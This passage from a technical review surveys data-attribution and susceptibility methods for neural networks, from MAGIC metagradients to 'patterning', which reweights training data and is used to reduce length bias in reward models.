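Another approach is to calculate how the weights ρᵢ of the training examples affect an actual training run. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do this exactly, apart from rounding. They fix the network's initial parameters and the order of the batches, so the final network depends only on the example weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the derivative of the query loss with respect to these weights a metagradient.

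For plain SGD with T steps and b examples per batch, the chain rule gives the derivative by working backwards. Start with D_T, the gradient of the query loss at the final weights. Then for each earlier step t,

D_t = (I − ηH_t) D_{t+1}

where H_t is the Hessian of that step's batch loss. The vector D_t measures how a small change to the weights at step t would affect the query loss at the end of training. Each time example i appears in a batch, it contributes −(η/b) D_{t+1} · ∇ℓᵢ(w_t), and its influence is the sum of these contributions.

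The calculation uses the weights from every training step, and storing them all would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm keeps only some checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them to recover the missing weights, as *GUILD* (2026) explains in applying MAGIC to imitation learning. The whole calculation takes three to five times as long as training the network once.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeated the same training run with random sets of 1 per cent of the data deleted. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model. EK-FAC and TRAK scored at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. Its accuracy fell as the share of deleted data grew towards 20 per cent, because it relies on a derivative, which is accurate only for small changes.

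These scores are not comparable with the BIF's because Kreer and colleagues removed at least 30 per cent of the data under study and ranked queries within a subset, while Ilyas and Engstrom rank subsets for each query. The gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC also partly reflects the choice of target, since EK-FAC doesn't use the batch order and so can't predict effects specific to one run.

MAGIC needs a new backward calculation for every query, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of queries. It also requires the result of training to change smoothly with the weights given to the training examples, which isn't the case for many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a network already trained for a few hundred steps fixed this, but the calculation then leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

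SOURCE, a related method that Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates an example's total influence by combining estimates from checkpoints along the training run. Lee and colleagues point out that if an example helps early and harms later, the two effects can cancel in the total. The total still correctly measures the effect of leaving the example out of the whole run, but it doesn't show when the example mattered.

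### What counts as the true influence

Retraining a network on the same data with a different random seed usually gives a different result. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of results over training runs. Removing an example can change the average result, the spread, or both. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

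This leaves three definitions of the true influence of an example:

- For the BIF, it is the change in an average over the local posterior, a distribution that the researcher chooses.
- For MAGIC, it is the change in the result of one run with the same starting weights and batches.
- For Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it is the change in the distribution of results over many runs.

Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case of the distributional definition that uses the average as the summary and replaces the distribution over runs with the local posterior. They expect it to predict the results of retraining if SGD approximately samples from the posterior. That condition is stronger than necessary for predicting small changes in the average. In the earlier model with two weights, SGD had the wrong variance in each direction, but its average position still moved with the minimum,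 as the posterior average does.

In the one-weight model, all three definitions agree closely when the learning rate is small and training is long. Without a penalty, the example with value 3, one of 100, shifts both the posterior average and the average over long SGD runs by 0.03 per unit of importance. A single run can differ because its result depends on how recently the example appeared in a batch. With batches of 10, the derivative for one run has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.006 at a learning rate of 0.01, or 0.021 at a learning rate of 0.1.

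Shorter training limits the response in flat directions, much as the penalty γ does, but the two limits don't match. Suppose nβ = γ = 100, and gradient descent starts at the minimum and runs until a direction of curvature 1 has made half of its full response to a change in the data:

| Curvature | Share of full response, local posterior | Share of full response, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
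| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

No single value of γ reproduces the effect of stopping early in every direction.

The two definitions can also give different changes in the spread. Suppose the 100 numbers have variance 1. Deleting the data point with value 3 leaves less evidence, so the posterior variance rises by about 1 per cent. It also removes an outlier that added to the gradient noise, so the variance of SGD's results falls by about 8 per cent. An observable that depends mainly on the spread would therefore respond in opposite directions under the two definitions.

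Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general link for networks. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate and training converges to a minimum, the derivative through a run approaches the classical influence function plus a part in flat directions. They also assume that the example's loss has no slope in those directions at the minimum. The flat part depends on the history of the run, so the classical formula can't predict it. On a small network trained to predict concrete strength, the correlation between the two predictions reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat part hardly affected the outputs. The BIF reduces to the same classical formula for a narrow posterior around a well-curved minimum, so all three definitions give similar average effects there.

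The BIF and the derivative through a typical run can both miss the effect of deleting an example when runs end in different solutions. Suppose half of all runs end with a query loss of 0.2 and half with 0.6, and deleting an example moves 5 per cent of all runs from the worse solution to the better one. The average loss falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The BIF misses this change because its samples stay near one solution. The derivative misses it because a very small change in the example's weight would leave the run in the same solution.

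Such effects are also hard to confirm by retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that tests that remove a single example often seem to contradict influence functions because the change is small compared with the variation between runs. In the example above, it would take about 200 runs with the training example and 200 without it to reduce the standard error to 0.02, the size of the effect.

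## Sensitivity to the data distribution, across training and across tasks

The effect of removing one training example is often too small to detect among the differences between training runs. Replacing a tenth of the data with computer code or legal text has a larger effect and is closer to the choices people make when assembling a training set. The same samples of weights give the response to both kinds of change.

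### From one example to a distribution

The loss on a probe distribution q′ is the average of the losses on its examples, so the susceptibility to q′ is the average of their susceptibilities χ_z:

χ(q′) = average over z from q′ of χ_z

Baker and colleagues traced the response to computer code back to single tokens this way. If q′ is the training distribution, the average is zero, because mixing in more of the same data leaves the distribution unchanged.

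Strong responses of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in some code are spaces, each with a susceptibility of −3 for a certain attention head, and the other tokens each have a susceptibility of +1. The head's average response to the code is zero, although the head responds to every token. Removing the spaces would change the average to +1.

The formula also implies that the response to a probe of half code and half legal text is the average of the responses to code alone and legal text alone. If code helped a network only when the data also included legal text, that interaction would be a second-order effect, which the susceptibility does not measure.

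A probe can also consist of one kind of token, such as all the closing brackets. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls the average over such a group a per-pattern susceptibility. Computing it at several checkpoints shows how a network's response to that kind of token develops.

### A small transformer during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked these responses through the training of the two-layer transformer in which Baker and colleagues had separated the induction heads. The transformer has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context has a vector of 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues computed these vectors for 260,000 tokens at each of four checkpoints, from step 900 to step 49,900.

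To visualise the vectors, they used UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions so that each point keeps roughly the same near neighbours. The result was a long, thin shape, which they nicknamed the "rainbow serpent". It is long because one direction, along which all the heads respond alike, explained 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end.

At step 9,000 most kinds of token were mixed together in the map. By step 17,500 its body had thickened, with word endings along one side and tokens that complete repeated sequences along the other. Over the same interval, the second principal component's share of the variance among the repeated-sequence tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. This is consistent with independent evidence from earlier studies, which measured the attention heads directly and found that the induction circuit forms at about this time.

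The map also had a fin that nobody had reported before, made up of spaces that follow other spaces and ordered roughly by how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transformer develops some structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they don't explain how it would work. There may be a simpler explanation. A long run of spaces makes another space more likely, so the susceptibilities could change steadily with the length of the run because the prediction becomes more confident, without any counting.

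UMAP can distort large distances and make sparse regions look as dense as crowded ones, so the length of the fin doesn't measure the strength of the response. The first three principal components contain 98.4 per cent of the variance, but a plot of them doesn't show the fin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fin depends on the remaining components, so a conspicuous shape on the map can come from a very small part of the total response.

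UMAP can also create false clusters when it considers too few neighbours. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. Without using UMAP, they also plotted the average susceptibility of spaces for each head and found that it changes with the number of preceding spaces. All four transformers they trained from different seeds developed a fin, although in two of them it began as a separate cluster and joined the body later. The fin is therefore a real and repeatable pattern in the susceptibilities, but we cannot tell from the map what computation produces it.

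The original study did not change the data. Wang and Murfet later retrained the transformer on text in which they had shortened every run of spaces to a single space. The fin lost its shape, and its tokens spread out towards one end of the body. In another experiment, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared, with its tokens ordered by the number of brackets preceding them.

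These experiments are weaker tests than they look. Wang and Murfet chose the changes by looking at the map, so the results don't test a calculated response. They also drew the new fin using the modified text. The original text contains few long runs of brackets, so it could hardly have produced such a fin in any network. A map of the original transformer's responses to the modified text would show whether the fin required retraining, but the published maps don't include one.

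### Clusters of tokens in Pythia

Gordon, Baker and colleagues, in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for groups of tokens without relying on a map. They computed susceptibility vectors in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. After removing the response that all heads share, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours in susceptibility space.

A good cluster in such a network has many links inside it and few leading out. Conductance measures this as the total weight of the links that leave a set, divided by the total weight of all the links at its members. If those weights are 400 and 2,000, the conductance is 0.2. A small set chosen at random has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

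The search starts from a random token and ranks the others by personalised PageRank, which scores each token by how often a random walk visits it when the walk keeps returning to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the set of tokens above the cut has the lowest conductance. The next search leaves out the tokens this one found, so that the large, poorly separated mass of tokens in the middle doesn't keep coming up.

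This procedure found 510 clusters. It sometimes put different uses of the same token in different clusters, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis. Some clusters contain different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them by hand. They examined 30 random clusters more closely and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. This shows that people can recognise what the tokens in a cluster have in common, but not that the model processes those tokens in a common way.

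Their theory treats the probabilities of each next token in each context as a large table and breaks it into patterns by singular value decomposition. A token's susceptibility is then, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the model's responses to pairs of these patterns, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar susceptibilities in any model. A cluster of tokens could therefore reflect regularities in the text more than anything specific to the trained model. Running the same search on an untrained Pythia-14M would help distinguish these two explanations.

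Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, many of which people can interpret. Gordon and colleagues counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match.

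The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, because none were available for Pythia-14M. This may have lowered the number of matches. But both methods would pick up any property obvious from the text, such as a token being an opening bracket, so a match is limited evidence that they detect the same internal mechanism. Gordon and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the figure.

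They then tested whether the same groups of tokens stay together in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, the clusters had conductances well below 1, while random sets stayed near 1. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because many clusters consist of a single repeated token. Sets of tokens matched by spelling and immediate context would be a stronger one. Searching the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, which might reflect noisier sampling or a wider range of responses.

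The evidence for the clusters comes from human judgement, sparse autoencoders and other Pythia models. Gordon and colleagues did not retrain a model on changed data.

### Data with a physical parameter

Physical data often depend on a quantity that can vary smoothly, such as temperature, so one can change the distribution by varying that quantity instead of mixing in a probe dataset. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues studied the response to this kind of change in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*.

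If the data come from a distribution q_h(x), the loss at h is the average of ℓ(w; x) over q_h. Differentiating it gives another covariance, this time over the data:

∂L_h/∂h = Cov_x[∂(log q_h)/∂h, ℓ(w; x)]

Putting this into the static response identity gives one covariance inside another:

χ(h) = −Cov_w[φ, Cov_x[∂(log q_h)/∂h, ℓ(w; x)]]

The outer covariance is taken over weights drawn from the local posterior for data at h. The formula holds at any h, not only at a starting point h = 0.

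Their first system was percolation. Each site of a 16 by 16 grid is occupied with probability h, and the data include only grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. If K is the number of occupied sites, ∂(log q_h)/∂h equals K/[h(1 − h)] plus a constant, so

χ(h) = −Cov_w[φ, Cov_x[K, ℓ(w; x)]] / [h(1 − h)]

We can check the division by h(1 − h) on a single site with no path condition. The covariance of K with the loss is h(1 − h) times the difference between the loss on an occupied site and the loss on an empty one. Dividing by h(1 − h) leaves that difference, which is the rate at which the average loss changes as the fraction of occupied sites increases.

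Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict the sites one at a time, on grids with h spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6. They used the loss at h as the observable. The susceptibility of this loss was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero during training. They take this to mean that the transformer first fit the middle of the range and later became calibrated across all of it.

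Most sites can be occupied or empty without affecting whether a path exists, so the total loss gives little information about percolation. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites already revealed. This contribution was positive at every h and largest at low h. They predicted that data with lower h would make percolation easier to learn.

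One experiment tested the prediction by retraining transformers with more weight on low or high values of h. Each transformer received the lower half of a grid and completed the upper half, and the experiment measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Transformers learned to produce tall clusters sooner when trained mostly on low h and later when trained mostly on high h. Three simpler quantities predicted this less clearly: the loss at each h, the size of its gradient, and the overlap between that gradient and the gradient for critical sites.

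The retraining tests the prediction directly on a real change of data, but it confirms only the direction. It also differs slightly from the change the formula describes. The transformer receives h as an input, which the formula holds fixed while changing the grids, whereas the retraining data always contain the correct h. Someone who knew the task might have made the same prediction without a susceptibility, because grids at low h have few spare occupied sites and so presumably contain more critical ones.

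When data have no natural parameter, Hitchcock and colleagues choose a quantity ψ(x) and define q_h as proportional to q(x)exp[hψ(x)], so that raising h gives more weight to examples with a large ψ. The inner covariance at h = 0 is then Cov_x[ψ, ℓ]. They applied this to a transformer that predicts the motion of 64 particles falling and colliding in a box, with ψ as the total collision force.

When only the attention heads could vary, the excess loss had a positive susceptibility to ψ early in training, meaning that more collisions would raise it. The susceptibility became negative just as the transformer's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network's loss showed no such change.

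For the particles, they compared the susceptibility only with the collision error and did not retrain on altered data. The timing supports their interpretation, but the sign is less reliable because the susceptibility includes the density term, which can reverse it. This term appears because their observable has the same form as the one for single attention heads.

### Where an agent starts

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. There is no fixed dataset to perturb, so Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues changed how often the agent starts in each situation (*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, 2026).

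They replaced the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward the policy earns, and sampled from a distribution proportional to exp[−nβG(w)] times a prior. A policy's average reward is an average over starting situations, so starting more often in one of them changes the regret linearly, apart from a constant. The static response identity therefore still applies.

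The environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese and earns more by reaching it sooner. In the main experiments, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Training typically passed through three phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that costs no extra steps.
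- In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese from any start.

The phase 1 policy ignores the cheese, but Elliott and colleagues found that the susceptibilities already distinguished some starts that the policy treats alike. Two groups stood out among the starts from which the policy can't reach the cheese: those with the mouse on the top row and the cheese just below the corner, and those with the mouse by the left wall and the cheese just to the right of the corner.

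They suspected that these starts help the agent reach phase 3, and tested this by removing them and retraining. As a control, they removed the mirror-image starts near the opposite corner instead.

| Training starts | Runs | In phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35% | 91% |
| Control starts removed | 100 | 37% | 89% |
| Flagged starts removed | 100 | 18% | 67% |

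This is good evidence that the susceptibilities had picked out starts that matter for training. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation than the latent "understanding" of the environment that Elliott and colleagues also see in the susceptibilities. In phase 1 the mouse ends up stuck in the corner, one step from the cheese. If a small change in the weights made it move down 1 per cent of the time, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of reaching cheese just below the corner within 50 steps, but only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching cheese one cell further down. The flagged starts are therefore where slight changes to the policy bring the most new reward, and removing them takes away an easy route to improvement that the control starts don't offer.

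In phase 3 the policy worked equally well from every direction, but the susceptibilities initially fell into two clusters. They were low for starting positions that the phase 2 policy could already solve (those with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both) and large and positive for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine from phase 2 for the first group and adds a more complex one for the second.

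Similar clusters appeared when the cheese could be anywhere in every episode and training therefore favoured no direction. In 79 per cent of 101 runs, one or two of the four straight directions had distinctly low susceptibilities, and which ones did depended mainly on the network's initial weights. Retraining with the mouse starting directly to the right of the cheese in 30 per cent of episodes made that direction alone stand out in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15 per cent under uniform training.

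The two clusters gradually merged during phase 3. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) had already reported that the estimated local learning coefficient falls throughout this phase while the policy hardly changes. In ten runs, Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between this coefficient and the distance between the clusters. Both quantities fall steadily with time, so they would be highly correlated even if they had different causes.

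To check whether the clusters reflect how the network works, they used activation steering, which alters a network's internal activations while it runs. They recorded the activations for a given position, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then added larger and larger multiples of the difference to the original activations until the network no longer output a move towards the cheese.

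Under uniform training, the directions with low susceptibilities were harder to steer. In the second of the network's two fully connected layers, they needed a larger multiple in 76 per cent of 79 runs. There was no clear difference in the second convolutional block, and in the first block these directions were slightly easier to steer.

Steering is a separate measurement from the susceptibilities, so the agreement is informative, but it could arise without two routines. The density term makes a start's susceptibility low if random changes to all the weights do little harm there. Low values may therefore mark the directions in which the policy is most robust, and a robust policy would also resist steering. Elliott and colleagues also offer as support a strong correlation between a direction's susceptibility and its average regret under the posterior. The density term explains part of this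 correlation, because that average is part of the susceptibility.

The two methods also gave conflicting results. When the cheese was in the corner in half of the episodes, starts directly to the right of or below the cheese were harder to steer in nearly all runs, including 63 in which the susceptibilities did not distinguish them from other starts. The differences in steering did not shrink as the clusters merged in phase 3. The absence of clusters is therefore not evidence that a network handles every direction the same way.

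## Choosing data from measured responses

In the experiments that shortened runs of spaces or removed an agent's starting positions, researchers chose the data changes themselves. In work presented at ICML 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed calculating the change instead. Their method, patterning, starts from a desired change inside the network and uses the response matrix in reverse to find data that should produce it. Experiments with patterning are the strongest available test of the linear response picture, because researchers change the data and train new networks.

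### Inverting the response matrix

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of several observables, and let dq be the change in the share of the data that each example makes up. By the static response identity, a small dq changes the averages by

dμ = nβ X dq

where the response matrix X has a row for each observable and a column for each example. Patterning fixes the wanted dμ and solves for dq. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different changes of data would give the same dμ. The pseudo-inverse X† picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

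dq = (1/nβ) X† dμ

Elliott and Murfet explain this calculation through the singular value decomposition, which breaks X into pairs of patterns, u across the observables and v across the examples, each pair with a singular value σ that measures how strongly they are linked. Changing the data along v moves the averages along u by nβσ. The pseudo-inverse therefore splits dμ into the patterns u, divides each part by its σ, and adds up the matching patterns v with the results as weights. If part of dμ matches none of the patterns u, no small change in these data can produce that part.

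In practice, one can reweight the same training examples, giving example i the weight ρᵢ = 1 + αsᵢ, where s = X†dμ and α sets the strength of the intervention.

### How a small singular value magnifies errors

Suppose nβ = 1 and two observables respond to two probe datasets. The rows of X are (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05), so each probe raises both observables by nearly the same amount. The singular values are 2 for moving the observables together and 0.1 for moving them apart. Raising both by 0.01 requires adding 0.005 of each probe. Raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 requires adding 0.1 of the first probe and subtracting 0.1 of the second, a change twenty times as large.

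Now suppose the sampler gets every entry wrong by 0.06, so that the estimated rows are (0.99, 1.01) and (1.01, 0.99). The estimate still gives the right answer for moving the observables together. But for moving them apart, the solution it gives is to remove 0.5 of the first probe and add 0.5 of the second. With the true X, this moves them in the wrong direction by five times the intended amount. In general, as Elliott and Murfet note, an error of size δ in X can cause an error of order δ/σ² in X†.

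Their remedy is ridge regularisation, which replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) for some small positive λ. This factor can never exceed 1/(2√λ). The table shows how much of the wanted separation each method would produce in the example, with λ = 0.04:

| Error in each entry of X | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 167% | 14% |
| 0.06 | −500% | −5% |

Ridge regularisation prevents the large mistake, but it also removes most of the effect when the matrix is exactly right. In the strong direction, though, it still produces 99 per cent of the wanted change. It can't recover a weak response that the sampler did not measure.

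### Promoting and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to the small transformer in which susceptibilities had separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. They used that separation, the second principal component, as the target change. When the target is a single pattern u, the solution is the matching pattern v scaled by 1/σ. They set the scale by hand, so the error in 1/σ didn't matter.

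Each token has a value on this component, and tokens that complete repeated sequences have strongly negative values. During training, Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on tokens with values below −2 by a factor of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four transformers with each factor, for up to about 20,000 steps.

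Almost no induction heads formed with a factor of 0. They formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly with factors of 2 and 4. Transformers trained with a factor of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet plot the speed-up but don't give it as a number of steps. The static response identity doesn't predict timing.

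The effect was also not proportional to the weight. In one transformer per setting, the second component explained 0.98 per cent of the variance with a factor of 0, 2.96 per cent with 1, 2.88 per cent with 2 and 2.16 per cent with 4. Suppressing the tokens also changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the transformers with unchanged weights had the lowest loss.

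A much simpler rule, selecting repeated sequences directly, might have worked as well. The induction circuit predicts repeated sequences, so removing them from the loss should hinder it, and Lee and colleagues had already sped up its formation by giving them more weight. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the transformer once.

### Two ways to check parentheses

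In the second experiment, a network must decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is incorrectly nested. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the nesting, while Equal-Count only compares the two totals. The withheld sequences show which rule a network has learned, because only Nested classifies them correctly.

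If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. Let χ_N and χ_E be the rows of susceptibilities at the Nested and Equal-Count solutions, where a positive entry means that extra weight on an example raises that solution's LLC. To favour Nested, the pseudo-inverse gives

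s ∝ [(a + b)χ_E − (b + c)χ_N] / (ac − b²)

where a and c are the sums of squares of χ_N and χ_E, and b is the sum of their products. If a = c, this is proportional to (χ_E − χ_N)/(a − b), so the examples to add are those with the largest gap between the two susceptibilities. When the rows are nearly the same, a − b is small and hard to estimate, just as in the two-by-two example. Wang and Murfet avoided this problem by using the gaps only to find extreme examples.

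Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences on 30 networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had trained in 2025. They then compared the average susceptibilities for the three networks that did best on the withheld sequences with those for the three that did worst. The sequences at one extreme, which they called "almost nested", would be correctly nested without two extra closing parentheses at the end. These should raise the LLC of Nested. The valid sequences at the other extreme had no pattern that a person could easily describe, so Wang and Murfet used invalid ones that were nearly as extreme. In these "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for most of the sequence.

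They wrote rules to generate more sequences of each kind and swapped them in for ordinary invalid examples. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on withheld sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the predicted direction. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, even though both rules classify all the added sequences correctly.

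Measurements of the LLC support the explanation in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" data raised the LLC of Nested solutions and hardly changed that of Equal-Count solutions, as intended. The "almost equal" data should have raised the LLC of Equal-Count solutions, but they lowered the LLC of both, more so for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the linear approximation. They had replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 training examples with "almost nested" sequences, which make up about 0.5 per cent of random sequences.

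The final datasets also depended on people recognising a pattern in the extreme examples, and someone who knew both rules might have designed similar data. An "almost nested" sequence breaks the nesting rule only at the end, so it gives a network little training in detecting earlier violations but requires exact counting. An "almost equal" sequence makes the bad nesting easy to detect and the unequal totals hard to detect. A fair comparison would use sequences that a person chose by this reasoning without seeing the susceptibilities.

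### Reward models that prefer long answers

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang et al., September 2026) applies patterning to a practical problem with reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can use the scores in training. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. People choose the longer response somewhat more than half the time, and reward models amplify this into a strong preference for length and elaborate formatting.

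They trained the language model Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles, ranging from short to long with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the incorrect response has it in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split.

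The observables were the losses on these three splits. The target was a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. A second target used fifteen losses, one for each of the three splits in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
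|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on Hard, and patterning raised its accuracy there by 14.2 percentage points. But with the three-loss target, the model lost about as much on Easy as it gained on Hard, and it became slightly less accurate when the styles matched. Patterning therefore weakened the model's preference for style without making it a better judge of content. The observables also came from RM-Bench, so it is not an independent test. RewardBench 2 is only partly independent, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets.

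The three-loss target had one severe side effect. Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to answer them. On the Easy version of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues traced this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one was a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard stayed the same. This is good causal evidence that down-weighting these pairs produced most of the fall. The fifteen-loss target nearly eliminated the fall but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by more.

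### Did the changes have the predicted size?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the size of the intervention separately from the theory. In January they set the token weights and the number of added sequences by hand. In September they tried a range of targets and strengths before choosing a three-loss target with α = 250.

At that strength, the formula predicts that the loss on Hard will fall by about 2. Random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 per pair, and loss cannot fall below zero, so the prediction could hold only if the model started with a very high loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they were outside the linear regime and took only the direction from the theory.

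Some weights also became negative. For these, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the positive weight, which isn't equivalent to using the negative weight. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the swap produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the negative weight would.

Even so, a linear response should at least get the relative sizes right. The fifteen-loss target allows a rough check, because it asked for different changes in different subjects:

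| Subject | Requested change in loss (Easy up, Hard down) | Change in Easy accuracy | Change in Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Harmful prompts | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

Code had the largest requested change but one of the smallest effects, while mathematics had half the requested change and by far the largest effect. We shouldn't expect exact proportions, because the effects were measured in accuracy rather than loss and the model already got nearly all the harmful prompts right. But the results provide no evidence that the formula predicts the sizes of the effects. With the three-loss target, one effect even went in the wrong direction in terms of accuracy, which fell on Normal although the target specified a lower loss there.

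A correct direction is much weaker evidence than a correct size. A random guess about whether a quantity goes up or down is right half the time. Many other methods would also predict the same direction, because giving more weight to an example usually helps with similar examples. Wang and Murfet count their results as further evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. The parenthesis experiment gives this claim some support because its prediction depended on the LLC, but the other results would be unsurprising even if SGD's distribution were far from the posterior.

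To test the size, one could retrain many times at each of several much smaller values of α and compare the changes in average loss with those the formula predicts.

### Would simpler methods do as well?

The obvious alternative for reward models is to give less weight to pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Wang and colleagues tried this in a single run. Accuracy rose by 30.0 points on Hard but fell by 41.3 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. With patterning, it rose by 12.2 points on Hard and fell by 13.6 on Easy and 1.5 on RewardBench 2.

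This comparison unfairly favors patterning because the length rule's weights were much more extreme. They ranged from about −1.5 to 3.4 for most pairs, while patterning's weights had a standard deviation of 0.56. If scaling down the length rule's weights reduced its effects proportionally, a version that matched patterning's gain on Hard would lose about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still be better, but by much less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned length rule might do better than the one they tried.

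Other evidence suggests that the weights reflect more than length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23 for the three-loss target and close to zero for the fifteen-loss target. When Wang and colleagues reused the three-loss weights to train other models, accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. A rule based on length alone would probably have transferred better to Llama, though Llama may respond differently to the same data.

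Methods that don't use susceptibilities have achieved similar gains. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it runs, without retraining. Its best reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, on a different model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model named after OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter style bias, scores 56.9 per cent on Hard and 83.9 on Easy. It matches patterning on Hard and does much better on Easy, although the underlying model is different. Patterning requires no new data, but estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

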